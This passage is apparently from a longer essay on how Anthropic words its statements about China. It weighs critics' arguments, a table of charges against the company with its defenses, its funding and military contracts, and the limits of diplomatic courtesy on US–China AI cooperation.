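So even with a strong bias of this kind, 44% would still have considered leaving. The cause of their fear is harder to establish. These scientists had watched federal agents arrest colleagues, and many were afraid of making a mistake on a grant form. The survey had no questions about AI companies' statements and ended months before ChatGPT came out, so it can't show that a phrase in a company's announcement drives researchers away. But it does show that people who hear such phrases may already be frightened, which is a reason to word announcements carefully.

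### How critics received it

In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), a Fudan University commentary, Yao Xu and Guo Borui respond to Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. They argue that Anthropic's warnings about risk reassure investors before a public share offering, that mandatory testing would burden smaller competitors, and that talk of a democratic coalition was partly an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration.

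Their best point is that the essay's proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons, which covers only domestic use, would apply everywhere if its purpose were the safety of humanity. This is a fair criticism of a company that describes its concern as "risks to humanity", because that phrase includes people outside the United States.

The other arguments are weaker. Amodei proposed testing only models above a threshold of computing power, so few universities or small startups would have to pay for it. The theory about repairing relations doesn't fit the dates well, since Amodei was arguing for chip controls in 2024, long before the dispute with the Pentagon. A warning about Chinese surveillance could also be correct even if Anthropic profits from it. Yao and Guo don't discuss whether the warning is correct, and scholars at a Chinese state university could hardly do so freely.

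Some American critics worry more about the effects of Anthropic's language than about its motives. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma and says his emphasis on hostility toward China creates the danger he wants to avoid. The journalist Robert Wright, who writes the Nonzero newsletter, has argued that casting AI as a contest with China makes it harder to get the international cooperation that AI's dangers require. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found the same logic in the June essay. These critics are right that rivals react to perceived threats, but Beijing has chip controls, blacklists and American military programs to react to, and a chief executive's essays probably add little to those.

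In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci accepts that Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound, but thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He also worries about opinion in democracies, citing a study that found that negative portrayals of adversaries make the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats. He concedes that the study was about the public, not leaders. He would prefer to start from what both sides stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their talks on strategic arms.

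That is good advice for the opening of a statement, but the statement still needs the evidence about the Chinese government's conduct. A company that left out Xinjiang to seem agreeable would be less honest, and the people interned there are Chinese citizens too.

Beijing's reaction makes it hard to tell whether better wording would have helped. In September the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions". It was objecting to the provisions themselves, which politer wording would not have changed. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint of another Global Times article, quotes an expert who called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". Researchers could separate the effect of the wording from that of the policy by showing Chinese readers the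 same restriction explained in two ways and comparing their reactions.

### Compare the words with the conduct

Readers who doubt a company's words can look at its actions. The table lists the main charges against Anthropic, each with the company's defense or the best defense available to it.

| Charge | Evidence for the charge | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Its principles cost it little | It expected the ownership rule to cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, when annual revenue was running at over $5 billion | A company that cared only about profit would have kept the money |
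| It gains when Chinese rivals are shut out | It competes with Chinese labs and asks the government to restrict them | It also asks for binding rules on its own models |
| It arms one side | It won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its engineers have reportedly worked inside the NSA | Democracies need to defend themselves, and it lost Pentagon business by refusing two uses |
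| It takes money from other authoritarian states | Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, helped lead a funding round in February 2026 | Minority investors don't control its models |
| It makes Chinese staff unwelcome | Yao's departure | It publicly praises Chinese researchers, and Yao thought most colleagues disagreed with the phrase he objected to |
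| It wants a lead first and talks later | The May paper says talks will go best when the United States has a large advantage | It has supported talks without waiting for such a lead |

On revenue, the record mostly favors Anthropic. A $200 million loss would have been about 4% of its annual revenue at the time, a real sacrifice but one a fast-growing company could recover in weeks or months. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead "at many points", but gave no figures there. Anthropic's wording about the sacrifice could also be more precise. In February 2026, during the dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei described the excluded customers as firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, but the rule covers any company that is majority owned from China, with or without a link to the party.

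The charge about rivals is the most serious. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public as it asked the industry to slow down. Anthropic's May paper also urges Washington to promote exports of American AI, which would include Claude. Anthropic's advice on China would therefore tend to weaken its cheapest competitors and bring it customers.

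But Anthropic has also taken positions that a company thinking only of its sales would avoid. Nvidia, which has lobbied for permission to sell more chips to China, supplies Anthropic with chips and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. Two months later, Amodei compared such sales to arming North Korea. He chose his words poorly, but he was hardly trying to please an investor. Anthropic probably believes what it says about China and also stands to gain from it. Readers can't separate the two motives from outside, so the company should disclose its interests in every statement on the subject. One sentence would be enough: "We compete with Chinese AI companies, and we could gain from the restrictions we propose here."

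Anthropic's military contracts are consistent with a belief that democracies should be stronger than their rivals, but they don't fit well with a claim to be worried for all of humanity, because the company's refusal to help with mass surveillance covers only Americans. Anthropic should either extend such limits to foreigners or admit that it has taken a side.

Anthropic's defense is weakest on Gulf money. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei acknowledged the investments would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that he wasn't thrilled about it, but that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. This is candid, and taking money from a government is less dangerous than giving it a frontier model. But Anthropic has applied a much stricter principle to Chinese-owned companies, including some that have nothing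 to do with the party's repression. It would be more accurate to say Anthropic is concerned about authoritarian states that can build frontier AI, which for now excludes the Gulf states.

Anthropic's record on talks with China is better than the May paper suggests. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that people from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere had met privately with Chinese AI experts in Geneva in 2023 to discuss AI's risks. In November 2026 Amodei applauded the new incident hotline between Washington and Beijing, though only in a footnote. Neither step required China to accept export controls first, or the United States to have a lead of one to two years. Anthropic could open its next paper on China with this record, which is the best evidence that its offers of cooperation are sincere.

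### What courtesy can't change

The seven steps can rid a statement of insults and errors, but they don't resolve the conflict of interest between a country that wants to stay ahead and one that wants to catch up. A Chinese developer who can't buy enough chips still has a shortage, even if Anthropic explains the reason kindly. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States will have to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. If he is right, the terms of a deal will matter far more than the tone of essays proposing it.

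Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute summarized Beijing's question for the Associated Press in September: if the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier AI safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" A company can answer in part that China needs no American chips to report a runaway AI agent or to learn how another lab stopped one, and that both countries would benefit from the exchange. Limits on how fast each country builds its models are different, because the chip restrictions would then help decide who stays ahead. A company that supports both the chip restrictions and a joint slowdown should admit that it is asking China to accept a disadvantage, and explain what China would get in return.
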